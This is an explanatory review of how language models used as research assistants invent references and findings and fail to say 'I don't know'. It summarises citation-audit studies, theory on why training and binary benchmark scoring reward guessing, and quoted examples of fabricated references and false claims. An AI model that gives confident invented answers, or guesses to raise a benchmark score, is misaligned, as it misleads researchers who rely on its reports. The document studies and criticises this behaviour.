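# Language models as research assistants: invented references, invented findings and unadmitted ignorance

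## Research questions answered from memory, and the ways the answers go wrong

Researchers use large language models (programs that produce text, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) to summarise literature, suggest papers and answer technical questions. Some of the answers cite papers that don't exist or report results that nobody obtained. Others are confident when the only right reply was that the answer is unknown. People usually call all of these failures "hallucination", but an answer can have any one of them without the others, so each needs its own name.

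The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* compares the process to a fill-the-blank guessing game.

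A language model answering from memory relies on the effect its training documents had on its parameters, not on stored copies it can consult. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) uses the usual term for this, parametric knowledge. A title that appeared on thousands of pages leaves a much stronger trace than one that appeared twice, which may leave almost none. The format of a reference, with its surnames, year, journal and page range, recurs throughout the training text, so the model can produce a well-formed reference even when it can't produce a real one.

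### Why researchers still meet answers from memory

In closed-book answering, or answering from memory, a model uses only what its parameters retain from training, with no search and no supplied documents. The problem may seem to be over now that the big chatbots can search the web.

Users can switch search off, and researchers who call a model from their own software, through the provider's programming interface, get search only if they request it. In the experiments in *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), each request listed the provider's search tool, which the model could then call or not. Leaving the tool out lowers accuracy even on old facts. Kale put 783 short factual questions to several models, all about matters from before May 2024 that their training could have covered. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, answered 75.5% correctly without search and 90.7% with it.

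Even a model with a search tool does not always use it. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to several models. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of them, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Part of the difference comes from the standing instructions each company gives its model. When the team gave o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478. In conversations donated by users, about 6% of ChatGPT turns (42,273 of 690,754) involved a search, though the share has been rising.

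Most of those turns presumably needed no search. Answers to unsearched prompts scored higher for factuality than answers to searched ones, and Amani and colleagues therefore think the models are fairly good at identifying prompts that don't need a search. But they may have scored higher because the prompts were easier. The comparison does not include the unsearched prompts with search forced on, so it cannot show whether searching would have improved the answers.

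A cleaner test uses questions whose answers no model could have learned in training. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions from news stories published after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of them. Mistral Small, which was instructed to search only for current or obscure facts, searched on 20%. It was right on 38 of the 39 questions where it did search, so the search tool worked but the model rarely used it. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast also did noticeably worse on questions without a cue such as a year or the word "recent". This is a concern for specialised scientific questions, which often include no date.

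Language models answer partly from memory even when they search first. Amani and colleagues split these answers into individual claims and found that at least 15% to 20% of the claims had no support in any page the search returned. In ChatGPT's answers, the unsupported claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

### What can be wrong with a reference

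A *fabricated reference* names a work that doesn't exist, while a *misdescribed reference* points to a real work but gives the wrong authors, year, venue or identifier. Niimi collected both kinds from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model whose training data end in June 2024. When asked for papers on retrieval-augmented generation (a way of feeding documents to a language model), it gave the exact title and first author of a well-known paper, but dated it 2023 instead of 2020 and listed it as a journal article instead of a conference paper.

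An *unsupporting reference* has correct details but does not support the statement it is cited for. The editorial *ChatGPT* (Emsley, 2023) describes one that the psychiatrist Robin Emsley received while planning a study of brain changes under antipsychotic drugs. The chatbot proposed the thalamus as a region of interest and supplied five references when asked. The first was a real, well-known study of brain changes over time, but it did not focus on the thalamus. Three of the other four were untraceable.

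In Niimi's opening example, GPT-4.1 was asked for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently they bought, how often they buy and how much they spend. It returned a tidy reference to a 2010 article by Chitturi and three co-authors. No such article exists, but much of the reference can be traced to its origin.

| Part of the reference | What GPT-4.1 wrote | Where it seems to come from |
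|---|---|---|
| First two authors | Chitturi, P.; Raghunathan, B. | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, co-authors of a 2007 paper on emotions and product preferences |
| Other authors | Sciandra, R.; Sikora, J. | No source identified |
| Start of the title | "RFM and CLV: Using" | A 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee on RFM and customer lifetime value (CLV) |
| Rest of the title | "Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | Made up |
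| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | A real journal, in which Webber published an article in 2013 |
| Year, volume, issue, pages | 2010, 12(1), 1–10 | Made up |

The surnames are real but the initials are wrong, and the 2007 paper has nothing to do with RFM. The made-up numbers are plausible, because Webber's 2013 article is in volume 14, so the first issue of volume 12 would fall around 2010. A reader who checks whether the journal exists, whether people with these surnames publish on marketing and whether the volume fits the year will find nothing wrong, and will discover that the reference is invented only by searching for the article itself.

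Niimi's explanation is that the model combined several real records by probability. This is inferred from the output, since nobody traced the computation, but it fits how models generate text. After writing "RFM and CLV: Using", the model has to produce another token, and if it has learned the real title only weakly, it may continue with a common marketing phrase instead. Niimi's measurements on 100 further references are consistent with this, since references to more heavily cited papers were more accurate.

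The line between misdescription and fabrication is a matter of convention. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, count a work as real if its title and authors match or nearly match, and treat a wrong journal as an error in a real citation. *CiteAudit* (2026) is stricter and counts a reference as hallucinated unless an authoritative source matches all its essential details. The paper on retrieval-augmented generation cited with the wrong date is real under the first rule but hallucinated under the second.

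A "hallucination rate" on the wide definition may count mostly real works with distorted details. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) sorted the references it had classed as hallucinated and judged 58.3% to be probably of this kind, 31% to be near misses and 6.0% to be outright fabrications. The narrower *fabrication rate* is the share of references that name no existing work. It also needs a stated denominator, because a rate calculated only over the responses that gave a reference leaves out every response that declined to give one.

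### What can be wrong with a finding

An *unsourced finding* is a specific empirical statement, true or false, given without a source. An *invented finding* is a specific empirical statement that no study reports. Two physicians, Alkaissi and McFarlane, came across both within a few months of ChatGPT's release and described them in *Artificial Hallucinations in ChatGPT* (2023). They asked ChatGPT how homocysteine, an amino acid that builds up in a rare metabolic disorder, weakens bone. ChatGPT named three mechanisms and cited no sources. Two were correct. For the third, ChatGPT took a real effect of vitamin K deficiency on a bone protein and attributed it to homocysteine, which does not have that effect.

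They then asked for references and received five. None of the titles existed. Each came with an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, but the identifier belonged to a different paper. The one for a supposed 2002 article on homocysteine and bone led to a report on titanium staples in urological surgery. So the same exchange contained true findings and fabricated references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for web addresses, which a model can make up whether or not the claim beside them is true.

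ChatGPT can also misreport publications that exist. Emsley went on to question it about publications whose content Emsley knew well, including some of Emsley's own, and several answers misreported them. Checking that a reference exists therefore doesn't verify the findings attributed to it. Emsley suspected that false references had attracted most of the attention because they are the easiest failure to detect. Sometimes ChatGPT invents both the publication and its findings. *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature*, a study of drugs for preventing migraine, included medicines that have no role in treating migraine, and ChatGPT produced credible-looking studies in their favour, in some cases with summaries.

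An invented finding can be true. Alkaissi and McFarlane also asked about liver involvement in late-onset Pompe disease, another rare metabolic disorder, and ChatGPT wrote a confident essay on it. They knew of no published report of such involvement, but they had picked the question because their own unpublished data suggested that the link might exist. Even if it does, the essay would still describe a finding that no study had reported, and a reader would wrongly conclude that somebody had investigated it. The case also shows that it is much harder to prove a finding was invented than to prove a reference was, because the two physicians could not rule out a report in a language other than English.

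### The word "hallucination"

Emsley objects to calling these errors hallucinations, because a hallucination is a false perception and a chatbot that supplies a non-existent paper has not misperceived anything. Emsley prefers *fabrication* and *falsification*, terms that the US Office of Research Integrity uses for scientific misconduct. Fabrication means making up data or results, and falsification means manipulating, changing or omitting them so that the record misrepresents the research.

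But misconduct suggests intent, so Emsley offers *confabulation* for anyone who would rather assume no malice. A reference, at least, can be called "fabricated" without assuming any motive, because the word describes the result, a citation to a paper that does not exist. The better objection to "hallucination" may be that it covers too much, as the disagreement over the redated paper shows.

### Failing to say "I don't know", and how graders score it

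*Abstention* is declining to answer or saying that one does not know. A model makes a *false abstention* when it withholds an answer although a valid one was available, and a *false commitment* when it gives an answer although only abstention was right. The related term *calibration* means how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a model attaches "90% sure" to a hundred answers and ninety of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level.

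Whether abstaining helps a model's score depends on the *grader*, the person, fixed rule or model that scores the answers. A language model used as a grader is called a *model grader* or "LLM-as-a-judge". Graders often work from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with points for each. *Binary scoring* gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. *Penalised scoring* takes points off for a wrong answer but not for an abstention.

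The two schemes can rank the same models differently. Pathirage and Srijomkwan also ran their news questions with search unavailable and "not enough information" as one of the options. Mistral Small answered 113 questions and got 69% of them right, which makes about 78 right and 35 wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered only 47, with about 37 right and 10 wrong. Binary scoring puts Mistral Small far ahead, 78 to 37. Take off two points for each wrong answer and Claude 3.5 Haiku leads by 17 to 8. With a penalty of one point Mistral Small stays in front, so the size of the penalty matters as well as its existence. (Both models did far better than chance on news they had never met, presumably because the wording of a question and its options often gives something away.)

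### The first episodes

Public argument about these failures began with Galactica, a language model that Meta, Facebook's parent company, released in November 2022 after training it on 48 million papers and other scientific text. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) describe building it to supply citations from memory by filling in a reference after a special marker. The largest version chose the right paper for 36.6% of citations in the running text of papers, and 69.1% of the time when asked to name the paper that introduced a given concept outside machine learning. This beat the search-based systems they compared it with, though they conceded that a model's weights may blend information together. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reported that some of the citations named real authors but led to papers that did not exist. Meta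 withdrew the demonstration on 17 November, after three days. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president at Meta, later maintained in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that it had been a research project, never a product, and that it hallucinated less than other models. ChatGPT appeared two weeks after the withdrawal, and the first checks of its references followed within months. Alkaissi and McFarlane published theirs in February 2023. In May, *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, by Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023), examined 115 references from 30 short medical papers that ChatGPT had written. By Emsley's account, 47% were fabricated, 46% were real but inaccurate, and 7% were both real and accurate. By September, Walters and Wilder had listed six such counts, covering 732 references, of which 51% named no real work.

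## Theory: why training and scoring lead models to guess

Removing mistakes from the training text would not be enough to stop language models inventing facts. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that under certain conditions a model trained only on true statements must still produce false ones, and they estimated how often. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalised the proof. They also argued that training produces a model that guesses when it lacks a fact, and that the tests developers use to compare models are then scored in a way that rewards it for continuing to guess. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

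### Recognising valid text and producing it

The proof concerns *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which can continue a text but has not yet had the further training, or *post-training*, that turns it into a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues divide all the plausible strings that a base model might output into valid strings and errors, and they count "I don't know" as valid. The error rate is the probability that the model outputs an error.

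They then use the base model as a classifier. In the *Is-It-Valid* problem, the classifier has to label strings as valid or erroneous. Half of the test strings come from the same source as the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this job, because it gives every string a probability. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to label a string valid when the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, and erroneous otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of test strings that this rule labels wrongly. The theorem is:

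error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid strings ÷ number of errors) − δ

The factor of two arises separately for each kind of misclassification. An error that the rule wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. For the valid strings that the rule wrongly rejects, suppose that they make up 30% of real text and therefore 15% of the test. If the model imitates real text well, about 30% of its output must also fall below the threshold. Hardly any of that output can be valid, because there are few valid strings and each one below the threshold has a tiny probability. Nearly all of the 30% therefore consists of errors, which is again about twice the 15%.

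The second term on the right is small whenever a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. For example, a question about someone's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones.

The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does. It measures calibration in a different sense from agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. Pretraining should make δ small. If too much of the output lay above the threshold, scaling down the probabilities above it by a common factor would improve the model's predictions, and training optimizes for such improvements.

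The bound can be very close to the model's actual error rate. Suppose a base model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

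### Facts that appear once

A model's overall error rate on birthdays depends on how often it is asked for one that was not in its training text. Kalai and Vempala estimated this with a method devised by Alan Turing and published by the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of somebody's birthday, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. If one of the 1,000 is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 don't contain that birthday. So about 20% of further statements from the same source should give birthdays that are not in the training text. The model can only guess at those, and 364 of 365 guesses will be wrong. This is why Kalai and colleagues claim that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

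The bound uses the facts a model saw once only to estimate how many facts it never saw. It does not mean that models fail on the facts they saw once. The supplement to the *Nature* article proves that a calibrated model can do about as well as the bound allows. The proof uses a learner that memorises every fact it meets, even once, and guesses only at the rest. Real models do not memorise everything they see once, so they make further errors.

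The "at least 20%" is also approximate. The full bound subtracts a sampling term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, this term is half a percentage point, and the minimum error rate for birthdays is about 19%. With a million, the term is nearly 12 points, and the minimum falls to about 8%. The error rate is a share of all responses, including abstentions.

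Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't eliminate guessing. A calibrated base model produces that answer about as often as it appears in the training text, and when the model lacks a fact, it guesses the rest of the time.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models simple enough to control completely, which predict each word from the one before. They trained the models on 10,000 statements about films and varied how often each statement recurred. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. This is the expected direction, but only about half the rate that a one-for-one relationship would give. The theorem allows for this because miscalibration also rose with the share seen once. The exact numbers varied so much between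 models that Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a guide to direction, not as a formula for predicting rates.

They also tried making calibration worse on purpose. While fine-tuning a small language model on invented biographies, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each near the end of training. False statements fell by about 40%, as the theorem would suggest, because the model now favoured facts it had learned well. But the result depended heavily on the type of model. In two versions of GPT-2, the tested models closest in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition cut them by only 8% to 10%.

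### Author lists, identifiers and titles

A paper's identifier is about as arbitrary as a birthday. You can't work out a PubMed number from a paper's title. If a fifth of the statements in the training data that give a paper's identifier are about papers whose identifier appears only once, a base model asked about papers in the same proportions should get about a fifth of the identifiers wrong. It has almost no chance of guessing correctly, because an identifier has millions of possible values.

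Author lists are less arbitrary, because a paper's topic narrows down who might have written it and people often publish with the same colleagues. The model can therefore guess better than chance, but it will seldom get a whole list right. If a fifth of author lists also appear only once, the same argument gives an error rate of somewhat under a fifth, and the wrong lists will tend to contain people who work in or near the field. The invented marketing reference, which had real surnames with the wrong initials, fits this pattern.

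A reference has several such details, and one wrong detail makes the whole reference wrong. Suppose the model gets each of four details wrong 20% of the time. The share of references with at least one error is 20% if the errors always occur together on the same obscure papers, but 59% if they occur independently.

But none of this explains why a model would make up the *title*, and so the whole work. Kalai and Vempala point out that academics advertise their papers, so even an uncited paper usually appears on its author's CV, on an institutional page and in several indexes. Few titles should therefore appear only once in the training text, and the theorem gives a low minimum rate of invention for them. Kalai and Vempala conclude that inventing titles is not statistically necessary. This is awkward for the theory, because invented references were among the best-known examples of the problem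 it set out to explain.

Kalai and colleagues repeat the point in *Nature* and offer a different explanation for invented references, that the model is a poor fit for the task. Even if a title occurred many times in training, a neural network stores it less reliably than a database would. The Is-It-Valid bound covers this case too, since a badly fitting model also misclassifies. Their example is an old kind of language model that looked only at the previous two words. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so such a model can't distinguish them and must choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

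This explanation is plausible, but it predicts much less than the seen-once bound, which one could in principle check by counting facts in a training corpus. Saying that the model is a poor fit predicts no particular error rate until somebody measures the fit. The premise that titles recur in training data is also uncertain, because Kalai and Vempala infer it from how academics behave, not from a count of any training corpus. Companies also remove duplicate pages before training, which makes more facts appear only once. The argument may be weaker for a regional journal or an old conference volume than for the machine-learning papers that Kalai and Vempala know best. Whether models reproduce more widely cited works more accurately is a separate, empirical question.

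### Are scientific findings patternless?

The seen-once theorem applies to what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts. The right answer to each question is drawn at random from the possible answers, and knowing one answer doesn't help predict another. Kalai and Vempala contrast these with systematic facts such as 572 < 120523, which a model can get right by learning the rule, without having seen them. Their example of an arbitrary fact is who ate what for lunch, where and why. They concede that if many people are "predictable eaters", a model may learn their habits and make fewer errors.

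Many scientific findings are partly predictable. A model that has read a lot of pharmacology can often tell which way a drug will shift blood pressure without having seen the trial, but it has no comparable way to work out that the trial enrolled 214 patients or that the reduction was 7.3 mmHg. The theorem applies mainly to details like these, which are close to arbitrary. Invented findings are therefore likely to have a sensible direction and made-up numbers, and a reader who judges an answer by whether it makes sense may accept them.

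The bound is also weaker for the direction itself, because a guess between two possible answers is no longer almost certain to be wrong. For multiple-choice questions with C choices, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result in which the factor of two becomes 2(1 − 1/C). With two choices the factor is one, so a model that can do no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones errs at least half the time instead of nearly always.

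Patterns can also mislead a model. When ChatGPT attributed an effect of vitamin K deficiency to homocysteine, it arguably extended a real pattern to a case where that pattern does not hold. In the theory, this is another example of a poor fit between model and task. The proof also assumes that the training text has no errors and that users ask about the same mix of facts as the text contains. But the scientific literature contains mistakes and contradictions, and a specialist is likely to ask about rare facts. Both differences should raise the error rate above the bound.

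### Models that may abstain

The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* allows for models that never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that looks up questions in a fixed database, does arithmetic with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Real text rarely consists of "I don't know", so a program that says it most of the time imitates real text very badly, and its δ is close to 1. The right-hand side of the inequality is then zero or negative, so the bound doesn't require the program to invent anything.

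So the bound does not apply to a model trained to abstain in post-training. It shows that a model which makes no errors on such facts can't also imitate text faithfully, and developers have no reason to want a chatbot to do that. They already give up some calibration. OpenAI's measurements, reprinted in both theory papers, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it.

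Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) do claim, in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, that invention is inevitable for every model. They list all possible models and all possible questions, then define the "true" answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about something. The construction is valid, but they count any output that differs from the true answer as a hallucination, so if model 7 replies "I don't know" to question 7, that counts too. The argument therefore shows that no model can answer everything correctly, which is a weaker claim than that every model must invent answers.

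The second argument from Mohsin and colleagues uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this in every case. But they consider only models that output yes or no. They note that a model could refuse to answer, and that this would reveal "incompleteness". For somebody asking about the literature, an assistant that sometimes refuses would be much better than one that invents papers.

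The theorem does not show how a model could tell which questions to decline. A model that abstained at random would lose correct and wrong answers in the same proportion. Some evidence suggests that models can do better. Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. It declined 63.2% of them, answered 16.0% correctly and got 20.8% wrong. When told to make its best guess, it declined only 1.5%. Correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed much the same, only about one in eleven of the extra guesses was right, compared with more than four in ten of the answers it gave without being told to guess. In that case, the model had mostly declined the right questions, though it still got more than half of the questions it chose to answer wrong.

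### Why a guess never loses

Binary scoring gives zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Somebody who guesses 365 unknown birthdays can expect one point and no penalty for the 364 wrong guesses, while somebody who admits to not knowing any of them gets zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing has the higher expected score whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer, and they rightly call the proof trivial.

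A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining the better choice. If an answer has probability p of being right, and a right answer scores one point while a wrong one loses L points, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L. Abstaining scores zero, so answering has the higher expected score only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To set this threshold at a chosen confidence level t, the penalty must be L = t/(1 − t).

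| Threshold t | Penalty t/(1 − t) | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary scoring) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 version misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds t.

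Exam boards have used such penalties for decades, including in India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, as exam instructions do. They call this an *open rubric* in *Nature*. If the penalty is hidden, how cautious a model should be to score best depends on a figure it hasn't been given, and developers could keep disagreeing about what that figure should be. Once the penalty is stated, the same policy is best whatever its size: the model should answer whenever its confidence exceeds the stated threshold.

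### What popular benchmarks reward

A benchmark is a standard set of questions with a scoring rule, and a leaderboard ranks models by their benchmark scores. In June 2025 Kalai and colleagues examined how ten benchmarks on four influential leaderboards score the answer "I don't know".

| How the benchmark scores an answer | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BBH | None |
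| Comparison with a reference answer by a model grader | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| Both of the above | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Automatic check of the output | IFEval, SWE-bench | None |
| Rubric with a ten-point scale, applied by a model grader | WildBench | Partial |

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam consist of expert-level questions and come closest to what a researcher might ask, but neither gives any credit for abstaining. WildBench is the exception, but its rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with faults such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score below an answer with an invented fact.

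The survey's ten benchmarks came from four leaderboards and are not a random sample. Some tests outside the survey reward abstention, such as AA-Omniscience, which deducts points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that such tests have little influence as long as the headline scores reward guessing. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but they note that calibration error doesn't measure whether a model invents answers. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

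Penalizing wrong answers reverses the ranking of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, as it did for Mistral Small and Claude 3.5 Haiku on the news questions. o4-mini answered nearly everything and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, so it ranked lower on accuracy. With a penalty of one point per error, o4-mini scores −56.2 and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. When the instructions told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead on accuracy too, at 21.8% to 20.2%, which indicates that the original ranking reflected willingness to guess more than knowledge.

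In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks discourage developers from adopting a fix in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of all questions, but correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. Accuracy also fell for Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave the fix out. With a stated penalty of one point for each wrong answer, the fix raised the scores of all four models.

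They report that it also helped when the question stated that there was no penalty for a wrong answer. That result is less impressive than it looks because the procedure was different. Abstaining has no benefit without a penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

The models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception, but stating the penalty wasn't enough to make them cautious. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the fix, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. An open rubric can reveal overconfidence, but a model still needs training or some other help to get rid of it.

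At least one developer has moved in this direction. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that adds one point for a correct answer and subtracts one for an incorrect answer, which sets the threshold at 50%. They consider this better than a threshold of zero but not right for every use. A researcher looking for references would probably want a higher threshold.

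### Is the scoring of benchmarks the cause?

That binary scoring rewards guessing is a matter of arithmetic. It is a further claim that this reward is why chatbots still guess, and the evidence for it is thinner. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by their benchmark scores. This is surely true to some extent, but their experiment shows only which choice a given score would favour. It does not show what developers chose, or compare models trained under different scoring rules. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's own summary of the work, says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and describes wrong incentives as part of the reason they persist. (Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which has some interest in an explanation that puts part of the blame on other people's leaderboards.)

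GPT-5-mini counts against the strong version of the claim, that developers follow accuracy scores alone. OpenAI released it even though it declined most SimpleQA questions and had lower accuracy than its predecessor.

The same arithmetic applies more directly to post-training. Much post-training uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters according to the rewards its answers receive. If a correct answer earns one and anything else earns zero, training pushes the model towards guessing, even if developers ignore leaderboards. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala blames post-training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. This seems the more convincing mechanism, because it acts on the parameters and does not depend on what developers choose to advertise. How much it contributes depends on the rewards each company uses.

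Rewards can also come from people, who compare answers and pick the one they prefer. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on such preferences reduces some false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A reasonably informed rater can recognise those errors, but an invented reference in a specialised field is much harder to spot. If raters also dislike hedging, they will reward the model for inventing references. Changing the scoring of every benchmark would not remove that reward.

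## Counting experiments: how often requested references do not exist

The theory sets only a low minimum for how often models invent titles, so researchers have to measure the actual rate. They ask a model for references, look up each title in bibliographic indexes such as PubMed or Google Scholar, and classify the references by what they find. Their choices at each step greatly affect the result. One study found that GPT-5 fabricated 51% of its references, and another found 7%.

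### The 2023 baseline

In the first week of April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short literature reviews and asked for at least five scholarly sources in each. They searched by hand for all 636 resulting references in Google Scholar, PubMed, Scopus, library catalogues, publishers' websites and elsewhere. When they couldn't find an article, they browsed the journal issue where it should have been. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's 222 references and 18% of GPT-4's 414 were to works that do not exist.

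The rate depended on the type of publication. GPT-3.5 invented 73% of the journal articles it cited but only 23% of the books, and for GPT-4 the figures were 18% and 8%. Each model invented 70% of the book chapters it cited, although the two cited only 33 chapters in total. A chapter's title presumably appears in far fewer places than its book's title.

Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had a substantive error, such as a wrong year or page range. Overall, only about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were both real and free of such errors.

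Walters and Wilder obtained these figures with fairly easy topics typical of first-year writing courses, including e-cigarettes, Brexit and the purpose of Stonehenge. They point out that papers for such courses avoid specialised science. A researcher with a narrow technical question in 2023 would probably have been given a larger share of invented references.

### Looking up titles by software

Later studies are too large to check this way. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 24,518 responses, and *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) classified 331,809 references. Both teams used software that searches several indexes for each title and scores its similarity to the closest result from 0 to 1. They treated a reference as fabricated if no title in the indexes scored at least 0.90.

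Xu and colleagues justified the threshold by comparing references in published papers with references that models had generated. Only 0.4% of the published references scored 0.90 or lower, against 50.3% of the generated ones.

The two teams measured similarity differently, so 0.90 does not mean quite the same thing in both studies. Xu and colleagues used the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other. The usual way to convert it to a similarity is:

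similarity = 1 − (distance ÷ length of the longer title)

Topaz and colleagues used a function from the programming language Python that finds the stretches of text two titles have in common:

similarity = 2 × (characters in shared stretches) ÷ (combined length of both titles)

Suppose the model omits the 14-character subtitle from a real title of 80 characters. The first formula gives 1 − 14/80, or 0.83, so the reference counts as fabricated. The second gives 132/146, or 0.904, so the reference passes.

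Titles that are reworded more heavily fail both tests. Xu and colleagues found 16 published papers that cite a well-known machine-learning paper, "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty", as "AugMix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". They traced the mistake to the citation button on a website that hosts conference papers. Compared with the real title, the wrong one scores about 0.57 on the first formula and 0.78 on the second. A model that learned the wrong title from those papers would be repeating a human error, but a lookup could still class its reference as invented.

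Real works missing from an index cause the same mistake, so both teams searched more than one index. Topaz and colleagues recovered 548 real works from outside biomedicine through OpenAlex, a general index. They also checked every apparent match by hand to remove near-matches to a different paper. This check can only reclassify matches as fabrications, and they acknowledge that they may have misclassified some real works whose titles were unindexed or heavily reworded.

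Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the references their software had rejected and found that eight were genuine: four were sources other than papers, three were poorly indexed and one came from outside the field. They also checked 400 accepted references and found no mistakes. Correcting for the 2% of rejections that were wrong would lower their estimate of the overall fabrication rate only from 50.3% to 49.3%.

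The correction matters more for a model that invents few references. If 2% of the rejected references were genuine, the software wrongly rejected about 3,300 of roughly 168,000 genuine references, which is also about 2%. A model that invented nothing would then appear to fabricate about 2% of its references, though this estimate is rough because it rests on eight cases. Where nearly all references are genuine, as in published papers, a larger share of the references the software flags will be genuine. When Xu and colleagues ran the same software on conference papers, it flagged 2,530 references, and people who checked them judged only 739 to be invalid.

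Lookups can also wrongly accept references. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, so a real title with invented authors counted as valid. In the field of digital libraries, the most common "valid" title was "Digital Libraries", which the models produced 96 times and which would match a real work regardless of the authors listed. Walters and Wilder also required the authors to match or nearly match.

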